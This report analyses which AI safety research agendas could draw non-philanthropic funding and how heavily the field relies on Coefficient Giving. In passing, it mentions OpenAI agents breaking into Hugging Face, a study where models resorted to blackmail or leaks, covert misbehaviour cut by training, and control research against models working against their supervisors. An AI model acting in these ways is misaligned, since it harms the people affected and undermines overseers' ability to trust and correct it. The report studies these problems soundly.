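# Which AI safety research agendas could attract non-philanthropic funding

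## The lines of work in AI safety and the kinds of money behind them

AI safety is the study of how advanced AI systems could do serious harm, and the practical effort to prevent it. People might misuse a model, for instance to design a pathogen or break into a network, or a model might pursue something its makers never intended. Some safety work happens inside the frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Much of the rest happens in nonprofits and universities, where a few philanthropic donors cover a large part of the cost. The largest donor by far is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

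AI safety research depends on one dominant donor, Coefficient Giving, which leaves it vulnerable in the same way as a firm with one dominant customer. This report considers which lines of work could find other funders, and which would be favoured if Coefficient Giving withdrew. Coefficient Giving has announced no withdrawal and is currently expanding, but these questions are still useful because they sort the work by who wants it enough to pay for it. That order need not match the order of importance.

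### Six agendas

Researchers use "agenda" to mean a line of work with its own questions and methods. The word fits laboratory research best, but it makes sense to apply it to advocacy, watchdog work and training programmes too, because they draw on the same donors.

**Interpretability** research explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer to produce the next word. Researchers record those numbers while the model runs, look for a pattern associated with a concept (such as a city, a programming error or a false statement), and strengthen or delete the pattern to see whether the model's behaviour changes. This work produces papers, software for looking inside models, and occasionally a detector that a company could run on a model in daily use.

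**Evaluation** means testing a model for dangerous abilities or tendencies, or testing the safeguards around it. The evaluator writes tasks, builds a mock environment such as a fake company network, runs the model in it and reads the records of what it did. Others on the team may try to persuade the model to do things it is meant to refuse. The result is usually a report, which may be public or only for the developer. Similar skills are useful for investigating accidents. When a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the developer site Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in two outside groups to study the breach. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, the chief scientist of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's premises for six days alongside two researchers from METR, a nonprofit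 that specialises in evaluations.

**Agent foundations** is mathematical and philosophical research on what goal-directed agents are and how one could be made trustworthy. A typical problem is what properties an agent would need in order to let people switch it off, even though being off would prevent it from reaching its goal. Researchers work with definitions and proofs, often at a whiteboard, and publish papers and long forum posts. They rarely need access to any particular model. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (thezvi, 2025), a guide for donors, groups the agenda with mathematics and decision theory, the formal study of how to choose.

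**Policy advocacy** tries to change what governments do about AI. Advocates draft clauses, brief legislative staff, answer official consultations and, in the more public groups, organise campaigns. They also have to read and assess proposals such as the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages that two members of the US House of Representatives presented in 2026. According to Leicht's *The Flood*, the draft would write a version of the most ambitious state laws into federal law and, in return, override many other state laws on AI. Leicht counts only a handful of advocacy organisations in Washington that do this sort of work for AI safety, and he thinks they share too narrow a set of tactics. Protest groups such as PauseAI work outside the legislature, and Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* mentions a planned march on Washington that will go ahead if 100,000 people sign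 up.

A **watchdog** monitors AI companies and publishes criticism or ratings of their conduct. Its staff compare a company's written safety commitments with its later conduct, record the gaps, and report them to journalists or regulators. The occupation is young: 80,000 Hours' *Archive* (2026), the back catalogue of a nonprofit that gives career advice, lists among its November entries an article by Rob Wiblin whose title calls making trouble for AI companies "a real job now". It is hard to name a natural employer for watchdogs. Even some of the press that covers the industry relies on the same donor as the researchers. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* discloses that Coefficient Giving is the outlet's primary funder.

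**Field-building** brings people into AI safety through training, fellowships, events and shared offices. Its staff read applications, run courses and pair newcomers with experienced mentors. The people they train then take jobs in the other five agendas or at a frontier developer. Coefficient Giving's *Capacity-building grants for AI risk* offers money for this work under the name "capacity-building". The boundaries of field-building, like those of the other agendas, are loose. For example, Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, is founding an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety, which could count as field-building or theory.

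Plenty of work falls outside these six. Redwood's own speciality is AI control, the design of safeguards meant to hold even when a model is working against the people who supervise it, which is somewhere between evaluation and engineering. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, a call from Coefficient Giving, claims that most activities that would improve the outcome have no significant project behind them, mainly because of a lack of promising applications. Its examples include advocacy in neglected countries and security software for frontier developers. A list of agendas is therefore a poor guide to everything that somebody might pay for, because it records only what people have already proposed and donors have already accepted.

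### Six kinds of payer

Donors include individuals, foundations and funds that pool gifts and pass them on. They want a result in the world and do not ask for a product or a financial return. However, Astral Codex Ten notes that some partisan organisations, especially candidates, cannot take certain kinds of institutional money, so they need small donors rather than a rich foundation.

All the other payers supply non-philanthropic funding: money that somebody hands over in return for something, or under a public mandate.

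Frontier developers are the most immediate source of non-philanthropic funding. They employ safety researchers and can hire outsiders for a test or an inquiry. AI companies also give support in kind. In August 2026, Thinking Machines Lab offered outside researchers credits on Tinker, its service for training models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). The grants are for safety research on open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download. Thinking Machines had recently released two such models itself. The company lists promising research directions but says the list is not exhaustive. Credits pay only for computation, not for expenses such as rent, so they can help an interpretability team, which can use a great deal of computation, but not an advocate.

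Governments fund AI safety work by running their own institutes and by issuing grants and contracts. Britain has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Governments can fund work that earns nothing, which makes them the closest substitute for donors. But they fund what their mandates cover, and mandates change with politics. Leicht calls the American centre "embattled", and the draft Act would provide new funding for it.

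Investors and customers belong together because an investor buys a share in a company expecting it to gain value, which happens only if the company eventually finds customers, such as a bank that wants its chatbot tested before public release. Investment can fund a safety company through its early years, but customers must eventually pay for its work. Some founders set up a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a stated public purpose. Unlike an ordinary charity, a PBC can take investment. The charter lets its directors weigh the public purpose against profit, but it doesn't bring in revenue.

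The law can also create buyers. A statute can require a company to buy something it would otherwise skip, as company law requires listed firms to hire an accountant to audit their books. This kind of payer depends on one of the six agendas, because someone must first argue for the statute, and the people who do so will not collect the fees.

The line between donors and other funders is less clear than the definitions suggest. The OpenAI Foundation is a grant-giving nonprofit whose wealth is a large stake in OpenAI. Transformer reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which is mostly Anthropic stock. TNW observes that founders' shares, employees' shares and corporate budgets all trace back to the same few companies. Donations funded by these shares are philanthropy in that the giver need not get anything back, but like company money,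 they are likely to shrink when AI companies lose value.

An agenda's fundability is how likely it is that a non-philanthropic source would fund it at roughly its present scale and with its present questions. The questions matter because a new funder may support the researchers without supporting the agenda. For example, if a company hires an interpretability team to find out why its customer-service model gives wrong refunds, the team survives and may use the same tools, but it no longer studies whether a model could conceal its aims.

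### How one donor came to dominate

Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and later the software company Asana, and Cari Tuna set up a foundation called Good Ventures to give away their fortune. In an account published by Stanford PACS, Stanford University's centre on philanthropy, Tuna explains that instead of hiring a large staff, they worked with GiveWell, which looks for unusually effective charities, to create a separate research project whose advice other donors could use too. That project became Open Philanthropy, which has been independent of GiveWell since June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017).

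Coefficient Giving (2025) dates its first AI grants to 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, when hardly any other large donor took the subject seriously. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, the couple first gave to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, and then to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017. Moskovitz personally invested in Anthropic in 2021. In early 2025 the couple moved the Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle, so that any gain would go to philanthropy and, in Tuna's words, to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". This history explains a good deal about the present concentration of funding, because a donor that arrives first helps to start organisations, which then return to it for more money as they grow.

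In November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving and turned its programmes into funds that several donors can join. Good Ventures remained by far the largest source of money. The month before, Coefficient Giving had said in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that the field needed other donors, partly to support areas and organisations that Good Ventures is not well placed to back.

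*Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving gave Redwood Research $36 million in the same month as the name change. When Smith asked Alexander Berger, its chief executive, whether safety infrastructure like Redwood would exist without philanthropy, he said that it "clearly would not". Berger has an interest in that answer, but the grant makes it believable. He argues more broadly that donors pay for public goods until governments are ready. Public goods also benefit people who don't pay for them, so each person is tempted to let others pay. He added that several countries have government safety institutes, but that these have struggled to keep their staff.

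### A hypothetical departure

The available evidence points to more giving. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, describes Good Ventures as "eager to accelerate their giving" and says Coefficient Giving is preparing for even more growth in 2027 and 2028. By September 2026, Coefficient Giving had opened *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders to launch ambitious new safety initiatives, and its AI teams were recruiting. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* argues that donors are ready to give but too few people can vet and place the money. Tuna and Moskovitz intend to spend nearly all their wealth within their lifetimes, so their giving will eventually end, but such a plan raises spending for years before then.

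A sudden stop would need some other cause. The donors could change their minds, or their wealth could shrink. Chen (2026), the founder of a platform for safety grants, asks in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* how likely it is that the frontier developers lose most of their value within two years, and suspects that Moskovitz's fortune, like that of other major donors, is heavily exposed to AI. One commenter guessed that this might do little damage, because safety funding would be worth much less if AI had stalled. That is a fair point about the urgency of the work, but organisations would still have salaries to pay. If the donors only changed their minds, the frontier developers and investors would still have money to spend on safety work. In a crash, they would be cutting budgets at the same time as the donors, so an agenda whose second-best payer is an AI company would have no independent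 source of money to fall back on.

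## Finding out who pays for an agenda now

Knowing who pays for an agenda today makes it easier to guess who might pay for it in future. A reader can start by listing the income of the main organisations that work on the agenda. The next step is to sort each item by its original source, rather than by any intermediary that passed the money on, and to record its date and how many years it has to last. It also helps to note which figures the organisations have kept private, because these can be larger than the published ones.

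Few organisations publish enough about their funding for anyone to work out properly who pays for an agenda. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks trends in AI and builds benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), publishes more than most, but even its disclosures are not enough for a full answer.

### Epoch AI's income

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more since June 2022, including five for 2026. Coefficient Giving gave $2.74 million in March for a tracker of data centres, $600,000 in July for computation and $22.7 million in October for general support. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which began as a vehicle for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave $195,000 in May and $451,000 in October. The five donations total $26.7 million, about 98 percent of it from Coefficient Giving.

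SFF is a less independent second donor than it used to be. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from a platform for public grant proposals, Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder of SFF's main round in 2026 and is covering $29.0 million of the $63.1 million recommended. SFF published those recommendations on September 30, so Epoch AI's October gift probably belongs to that round. Some of the remaining 2 percent may therefore come from the same fortune as the other 98 percent.

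Epoch AI also has clients. In 2026 it tested Google DeepMind's "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. It audited the FrontierMath data for OpenAI and did technical consultations for the EU AI Office. Its recent clients also include Bridgewater, Sequoia Capital's equities arm, xAI and the British government. These are the kinds of payer that would matter if the main funder left, but Epoch AI gives no amount for any of them. It titles the list "Collaborations and consultations", so some of the joint projects may have involved no fee. The list also includes METR, an evaluation nonprofit that itself relies on donations.

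Epoch AI aims to charge clients at least what industry consultants charge, to avoid accidentally subsidising them, and it puts any profit into its public research. This is some evidence that its work can attract non-philanthropic funding, but the main funder's true share is still unknown.

Epoch AI says that most of its funding comes from grants and donations. If that holds for 2026, clients supplied less than half of the year's income, and Coefficient Giving's share is between 49 and 98 percent. The first million dollars of client income would lower that share by about three and a half points, and $5 million would lower it to 82 percent. Even at the low end of the range, one donor covers about half the budget. Epoch AI also keeps part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. Any gains are another source of income with no published figure, and a crash that hurt its clients would wipe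 them out too.

### One grant, several years

The October donation has a complication. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the same support appears as a $68 million renewal over three years. A third of $68 million is $22.7 million, so Epoch AI has probably entered only the first yearly instalment. Both figures are honest, and they give very different pictures of the same year:

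| How one counts | From Coefficient Giving | All listed donations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, as listed | $8.6 million | $10.0 million | 86% |
| 2026, as listed | $26.1 million | $26.7 million | 98% |
| 2026, with the whole renewal in one year | $71.3 million | $72.0 million | 99% |

(The 2025 row leaves out a Schmidt Sciences grant, for which Epoch AI gives no amount.)

Booking all $68 million in 2026 hardly changes the 2026 share, but it leaves little or nothing from Coefficient Giving in 2027 and 2028. Epoch AI would then seem to have stopped relying on its main donor while it was still spending the old grant. A reader could just as easily see income triple in one year and wrongly assume that the organisation can now spend three times as much every year.

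Large multi-year grants are common. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses and now makes small grants, received $25.6 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025 to cover three years. Redwood Research's latest award is more than $70 million over two years. Coefficient Giving says that most of the grants above $20 million it has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026, so it is especially hard to estimate annual income from a list of this year's awards.

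American nonprofits file a public tax return, Form 990, which separates gifts from fees for services and so would show how much an organisation earns from clients, but a return for 2026 will not appear before 2027. US accounting rules also normally require a nonprofit to record an unconditional promise of several years' money as revenue in the year of the promise, so the official figures can overstate that year's funding and understate funding in later years. Spending is a steadier guide, because an organisation that spends $20 million a year needs about $20 million a year in funding, regardless of when its grants were awarded.

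### FAR.AI and its five supporters

FAR.AI, a Berkeley nonprofit that does technical research and runs events, looks better diversified. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five main supporters behind its 2025 funding commitments: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, and the AI Safety Fund, which AI companies set up through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. FAR.AI says this mix will help it withstand changes in the funding environment.

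Whether it will depends on the amounts, which FAR.AI doesn't give. Of the other donors, Schmidt Sciences gave about $10 million to AI safety in 2025 across 27 projects, and SFF recommended $34.3 million across 88 grants, according to Manifund. Both averages are below $400,000. The AI Safety Fund began with a little over $10 million for all its grantees. Unless one of these donors made FAR.AI an exceptionally large grant, or CSET gave it a very large sum, most of the $30 million must have come from Coefficient Giving. CSET isn't clearly a separate source either, since Open Philanthropy funded its 2019 launch with $55 million over five years.

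So a list of five funders can consist of one large funder and four small ones. This problem seems to be general rather than specific to FAR.AI. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient Giving staff member explains that even grantees the organization admires can be short of money, because some are trying to diversify their funding and money from other donors is scarcer than Coefficient Giving's own.

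It is also hard to tell which agendas FAR.AI's funding supports. Its plans for the $30 million include research on robustness and deception, a new technical governance team, fellowships for more than 20 people a year and a larger series of workshops. Without a breakdown, outsiders can't tell how much pays for research and how much for field-building. Epoch AI labels some of the gifts it receives by project, which helps, but the largest is for general support.

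### Money that is hard to sort

Some payers do not fit neatly under "philanthropic" or "non-philanthropic". For these, it helps to record what the payer gets for the money, which determines how to classify the funding. It also helps to record where the payer's wealth comes from, to see what could cause the funding to stop.

The OpenAI Foundation is the largest of the doubtful cases. Taylor (2026), in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, attributes the foundation's access to "significant resources" to OpenAI's recapitalisation, the 2025 restructuring of the company's ownership. The foundation appoints the company's board and has every reason to protect the value of its stake, which is a good reason not to call it independent, particularly if the grantee's work is criticising OpenAI. But its grants still belong with philanthropy because they buy no service. Manifund estimates that the foundation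 will give $250 million in 2026, and counting that as company money would make the field look much less reliant on donors than it is.

That estimate is uncertain, too. The foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as model safety. It had not published a list of these grants by November 1. Until it does, the money can't be counted as current income for any particular agenda.

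Gifts by employees of frontier developers are also philanthropy, since the employer gets nothing for them. The sums could become very large. The headline of Smith's interview mentions a $40 billion boom in Silicon Valley philanthropy, though Coefficient Giving itself says it is unclear how much new money will arrive, or when. Not every funder separates employees from their employers. The Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors and expects to give about $100 million in 2026, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Its caution makes sense for a funder looking into the oversight of those companies, because an employee who still holds shares has a stake in how regulators treat the company. That stake belongs in the note on where her wealth comes from, but her gift still counts as philanthropy.

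Wealthy people often give through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity where the donor takes the tax deduction at once and recommends grants later. Three of Epoch AI's individual donors gave this way. This complicates things on paper, but it is sensible to count the person, rather than the account, as the funder.

The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, by contrast, counts mostly as company money. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI helped to start it in 2023, using their corporate budgets to pay for research on risks from their own products. Several philanthropists also contributed, including Tallinn and Eric Schmidt, so it would be more accurate to split the fund between company and philanthropic money, but the shares aren't public. The classification matters little, because Manifund found no new grantees in 2026 and thinks the fund is winding down.

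Schmidt, who once ran Google, is both a donor and an investor, so his money has to be classified by transaction. A grant from Schmidt Sciences is philanthropy, while a stake in a start-up is an investment because he can expect to profit from it. Other donors in the field also invest. Anthropic's announcement of its first funding round in 2021 named four of them as investors: Tallinn, Moskovitz, Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which is now called Macroscopic and plans to give up to $100 million in 2026. They may have sold or given away their shares since, as Moskovitz and Tuna did with theirs, but anyone relying on the four to keep giving independently of one another in a crash should check first.

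Equity investment in a safety start-up can still be philanthropy. Coefficient Giving now buys equity in some for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. Manifund reports that, by default, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures keep no stake and donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. A safety start-up with this kind of backing has persuaded a donor but not yet an investor who wants a return, so its funding round is little evidence of whether the work could support itself commercially.

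Grants in kind from a company count as company money even when the company calls them philanthropy. Nvidia has committed computing power, which it values at $250 million, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents over five years. Mercor, which sells training data to AI developers, has set aside $5 million for safety research and will fund small start-ups only if they do not sell training data. A company can reasonably decline to finance its competitors, but a foundation would have no reason for such a rule.

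Government funding can also include money from philanthropies and companies. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million to the US National Science Foundation's $20 million programme on safe learning systems. The Alignment Project, a British government fund, has AI companies and philanthropies among its backers. Finding the original source of a grant can take two or three steps beyond the funder named in the award letter.

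### How large the main funder is

For the field as a whole there are two recent counts, and they disagree so badly that they cannot both describe the same thing.

Manifund puts Coefficient Giving's grants for AI safety at $409 million in 2025 and expects $1 billion in 2026. The 2025 figure is the sum of two funds in Coefficient Giving's public database: $324 million from its AI fund and $85 million from its general fund for global catastrophic risks, some of which goes to other causes. Coefficient Giving itself reports $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and says it is on track for over $1 billion in 2026. Its figures cover technical safety, security and field-building, but not biosecurity. Berger reports that Coefficient Giving directed a record of just over $1 billion across all causes in 2025.

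The $351 million covers only part of the AI work, yet it is more than the database shows for the whole AI fund, probably because the database is missing grants. For 2026, the two funds listed $287 million between them, while Coefficient Giving says it committed $352 million in August alone. Manifund found three large awards that had not been entered: $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving; the $70 million for Redwood; and $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute for mathematicians.

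The donors listed in Manifund's table gave about $566 million in 2025, 72 percent of it from Coefficient Giving. The forecasts for 2026 total about $1.85 billion, and Coefficient Giving's share falls to 54 percent, or 62 percent without the OpenAI Foundation's unpublished grants. These figures are rough, because several entries are guesses and some money is counted twice when one donor gave it to another to pass on. But they suggest that the field is coming to rely on its main funder for a smaller share of its money, even as that funder more than doubles its giving.

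The other count comes from a history of the field up to June 2026, compiled from 323 dated events, each with a primary source. It includes $764 million in itemised grants from every kind of funder, about $335 million of it from 2024 to mid-2026. That $335 million is less than Coefficient Giving alone gave in 2025, so the count appears to be incomplete. This casts doubt on the compiler's conclusion that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, which would make the main funder much less important than most people suppose.

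The main reason is that the compiler's list omits most grants. It itemises 79 over two decades, while the database of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has 232 for 2025 alone and is still incomplete. For 2024, the compiler recorded about $28 million from this donor for technical safety, while the donor now reports $168 million for a wider category. The donor's total for 2025 was not yet available.

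The compiler, by contrast, entered government programmes at their full announced budgets. Canada's institute is listed at C$50 million, which covers five years, and Australia's at A$29.9 million, which covers four. That is about US$7 million and US$5 million a year. Epoch AI's renewal had the same problem, but here the multi-year sums are all on the government side of the comparison. Even with that advantage, the entries total $339 million from governments, against $415 million from philanthropic funders. Governments lead only in the latest years, which are missing the most philanthropic grants. The entries still support the more modest claim that governments paid almost nothing for this work before 2023 and now pay a substantial amount.

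The sorting by agenda is even less reliable. Field-building has the largest total, $326 million or 43 percent of all the funding, because the compiler filed large government programmes there, including the taskforce that became UK AISI. Much of UK AISI's work is testing models, which most people would call evaluation. The figure could therefore mislead someone who runs a fellowship into expecting generous government funding for training programmes. Interpretability's total, about $1 million, is too low. The compiler listed venture investment separately, so the total excludes the $50 million that investors put into the start-up Goodfire. It also excludes the salaries of the interpretability teams inside the frontier developers.

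Manifund also runs a larger database, Trace, which tracks $3.5 billion across more than 4,900 grants. It is far more complete, but an AI assigns most of the cause-area labels, and the entries for funders that do not report are the compilers' best guesses. Trace itemises only 9 percent of one such fund's estimated $47 million in grants. This makes it a poor tool for adding up an agenda's funding, though it is good for finding out who has ever paid an organisation.

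The best evidence of the main funder's size is its own statement of what it has committed, because it doesn't have to reconstruct the figure from a partial list. Reasonable working numbers are about $350 million to $400 million for 2025 and about $1 billion for 2026, though grantees will spend much of the 2026 money in 2027 and 2028.

Neither count includes frontier developers' spending on their own safety teams, which the companies do not publish. The usual workaround is to multiply an estimated number of safety staff by about twice a typical salary, to allow for overheads and equipment. The result depends almost entirely on who counts as safety staff. It is unclear, for example, whether to include an engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests if the same training makes it a better product. Until companies answer such questions, every public count will make AI safety look more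 dependent on donors than it is, and the error will be largest for the agendas that companies already pursue.

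## Testing whether anyone else would have a reason to pay

While one donor covers the whole cost of an agenda, nobody else has much reason to offer. A company that can read the results for free will not volunteer to pay for them, so an agenda with a single donor may still have other possible payers. The way to find out is to pick one, such as a particular company or ministry, and ask five questions about it:

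- Does this payer capture enough of the benefit to justify the cost?
- Does the result come within its planning horizon?
- Does the work also improve a product?
- Can the payer live with an unwelcome finding?
- May it legally fund the work?

The same payer has to pass the tests. It doesn't help if a company would gain from the work but couldn't tolerate the findings, while a government could tolerate the findings but has no budget for the work. Failing the product question matters less than failing the others, because governments pay for plenty of research that improves no product. The list includes it because product benefits are the most common reason for a company to pay, and because they indicate which parts of an agenda a company would keep.

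### Why worthwhile work can lack a payer

The question about capturing the benefit comes from the theory of public goods. Suppose a project costs C, and the possible payers would gain b₁, b₂ and so on up to bₙ from it. Between them they should want the project whenever their gains add up to more than C. But a payer who decides alone compares C only with its own gain, so the project goes undone whenever

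max(b₁, …, bₙ) < C < b₁ + … + bₙ

Here is an illustrative example with invented numbers. A method for detecting deception in models would cost $2 million to develop, and each of five developers would gain $0.6 million from having it. The gains total $3 million, so the method is worth developing, but whether anyone develops it depends on how many companies share the bill:

| Who pays (illustrative) | Cost to each payer | Net result for each payer | Net result for each non-payer |
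|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | $2.0 million | −$1.4 million | +$0.6 million |
| Three developers | $0.67 million | −$0.07 million | +$0.6 million |
| Four developers | $0.5 million | +$0.1 million | +$0.6 million |
| All five | $0.4 million | +$0.2 million | none |

Real developers could easily afford $2 million. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $2 million every half hour, according to *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* in The Indian Express. But a rich company has better uses for its money than a project that loses $1.4 million, and it can't be sure of getting the other $0.6 million back. Anthropic's draft prospectus described the returns on its safety investments as unclear, according to *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, also in The Indian Express.

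A consortium of all five companies would leave every member better off, but each would do better still if the other four paid. Four can cover the cost but three can't, so the project ends if two refuse. The whole surplus is also only $1 million, and five legal departments could spend a good part of that on the agreement. Keeping the method from companies that didn't pay would give them a reason to join, but a developer without the method might cause the accident that the others fear.

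Anthropic's stance on slowing down AI development fits this pattern. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the company as saying it will host embedded evaluators (outsiders with lasting, employee-like access) on its own initiative, but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. Hosting evaluators costs little, whereas slowing down alone would lose Anthropic customers to rivals who would keep building dangerous systems.

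Even a perfect consortium ignores benefits to people outside it. Suppose that each developer gains only $0.2 million from the detection method, while the public gains $5 million from a lower risk of accidents. The project is now worth three times its $2 million cost, but the developers would gain only $1 million between them and would be right to refuse on business grounds. A government could count the public's gain and pay for the project out of taxes. Much of AI safety is probably closer to this version of the example, because most victims of a catastrophe would be neither shareholders nor customers of the company that caused it.

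*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines a similar problem with computing power in place of dollars. In Gan's economic model, a developer divides its chips among paying customers, research on stronger models, and safety research, so extra safety work must take chips from one of the other two uses. The baseline scenario assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if development proceeds at full speed. The chance falls to 51 percent if customers give up services worth about two months of their normal use and the developer does more of the safety work early. These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. In this scenario, nearly everyone alive would benefit, but only one company's customers would lose services, so Gan gives the decision to a regulator.

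A legal duty can give a developer a financial reason to pay for research. In the original example, a developer that pays for the whole project loses $1.4 million, so it will pay if the expected penalties for skipping the work exceed that amount. Audit laws create buyers in this way. The total cost depends on how the law is worded. If it required all five developers to do the same research separately, they would spend $10 million to gain $3 million, but if it let them share a supplier, the supplier could do the work once and charge each of them $0.4 million.

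Donors could also pay for only part of the research. If a donor put up $1.5 million, any one of the developers would gain by paying the remaining $0.5 million. So an agenda that narrowly fails the test might need only a much smaller donation. It might also pass later without any donation, if AI tools cut the cost of the research below what a single company would gain from it.

### Time, products, bad news and the law

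A payer values a benefit less the longer it has to wait. For example, a company that demands a 20 percent annual return would value $10 million received in ten years at about $1.6 million today, so it would not spend $2 million to get it. A government using a 5 percent annual discount rate would value the same benefit at about $6.1 million. In practice, governments are not always that patient, because ministers like to see results before an election.

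Companies have even less reason to pay for research with a distant payoff when that payoff is also uncertain. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) expected companies to favour training methods that already worked over ideas such as debate, in which two AI systems argue and a human judges who is right. Debate might eventually help people supervise systems that know more than they do, but a product team can't use it in the next release.

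A company's long-term promises don't reliably show how far ahead it plans, either. In 2023, as Gan recounts, OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent systems over four years. It disbanded the team responsible within a year.

Work that improves a product is easier to fund because the payer keeps more of the benefit. For example, a developer that makes its own chatbot more reliable attracts customers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a lot of safety research improves products in this way. He told Fortune that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). His company was about to seek investors, which gave him a reason to say this, but he is surely right that a bank would prefer a model that follows instructions.

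Commercial and safety interests overlap only partly, because businesses also want AI agents that pursue a goal persistently and find ways round obstacles. Delaney and colleagues note that some methods for preventing an AI system from seeking power would restrict this behaviour and make the system less valuable. A company might therefore pay for research on control only until control starts to reduce its sales.

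Unwelcome findings can expose a company to liability. If a developer's own research shows that its model can deceive people, a court may be more likely to find the developer negligent when the model does so. Companies could also design evaluations that their models pass easily. Delaney and colleagues doubt that hiring outside evaluators fully solves this, since a developer can choose one with an easier test, much as some firms have found lenient accountants.

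A good check is to imagine the worst plausible result and ask what the payer would do with it. A private report is enough for some work, because only the developer needs to know about a flaw to fix it. But if the purpose is to inform customers or legislators, a payer who can suppress the report can't be trusted to fund it. This applies to a government department with a favoured AI project as much as to a company.

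Legal limits matter most for advocacy, where they restrict what some donors and companies can pay for. They can also affect research. Rival developers may worry that joint work on how their systems interact could violate antitrust law, although the law allows some cooperation that benefits the public, such as setting standards.

### What companies publish

If these questions are any good, they should roughly predict which safety research companies do. Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them into eleven categories. Of these papers, 39 percent were about better ways of learning from human feedback, 24 percent about interpretability, 13 percent about robustness (making models behave acceptably on unusual or hostile inputs) and 11 percent about safety evaluations.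 The other seven categories had 11 papers in total.

Delaney and colleagues also asked how each category would affect a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its models. They picked out three categories that companies had neglected and would probably go on neglecting:

- "Safety by design" looks for new kinds of AI with stronger guarantees, and includes agent foundations. It takes too long and does nothing for current products.
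- Multi-agent safety studies what goes wrong when AI systems interact. A developer captures little of the benefit, partly because nobody may be able to tell whose system caused a failure.
- "Model organisms" are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour. The findings are alarming and could encourage lawsuits or regulation.

The forecast about model organisms now looks too pessimistic. Anthropic has published several studies of this general kind, including a June 2025 test of 16 models, which found that they resorted to blackmail or leaks in some scenarios. Delaney and colleagues had allowed for this, noting that Anthropic's researchers pioneered the approach and might continue regardless of the incentives. Their analysis left out the values of a company's leaders and staff, which seem to have mattered here. Relying on those values would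 be risky, because they could change faster than the company's commercial interests do, whether through a new chief executive or a bad financial year.

Their prediction about honesty was more accurate. They expected companies to study honesty more if the techniques showed promise, because a truthful model is more useful. In September 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research published a training method that cut models' covert misbehaviour about thirtyfold but did not eliminate it.

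Paper counts are an imperfect measure of what companies fund. Google DeepMind had a team on game theory and multi-agent systems, but multi-agent safety scored zero because the team's relevant papers fell outside the search. Developers also have a good reason to withhold some robustness research because it could show attackers how to get past the defences. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, so that count may reflect one company's interests more than incentives that all developers share.

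Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, used a larger sample and had almost the opposite complaint. They think companies focus too much on aligning and testing models before release and too little on what happens when people use them. They identified 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 generative-AI papers published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They sorted the papers with help from a language model and searched titles and abstracts for keywords related to particular risks. Only 4 percent of the companies' generative-AI papers dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion.

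Strauss and colleagues attribute this partly to commercial incentives, because companies hold the records of how their products behave and those records could help someone sue them. The headline figure is weak evidence for that explanation, because universities don't have chatbots to defend against lawsuits, yet only 6 percent of their papers covered the same areas. University researchers may have lacked data from real use, a problem Strauss and colleagues also stress, or may have been interested in other things.

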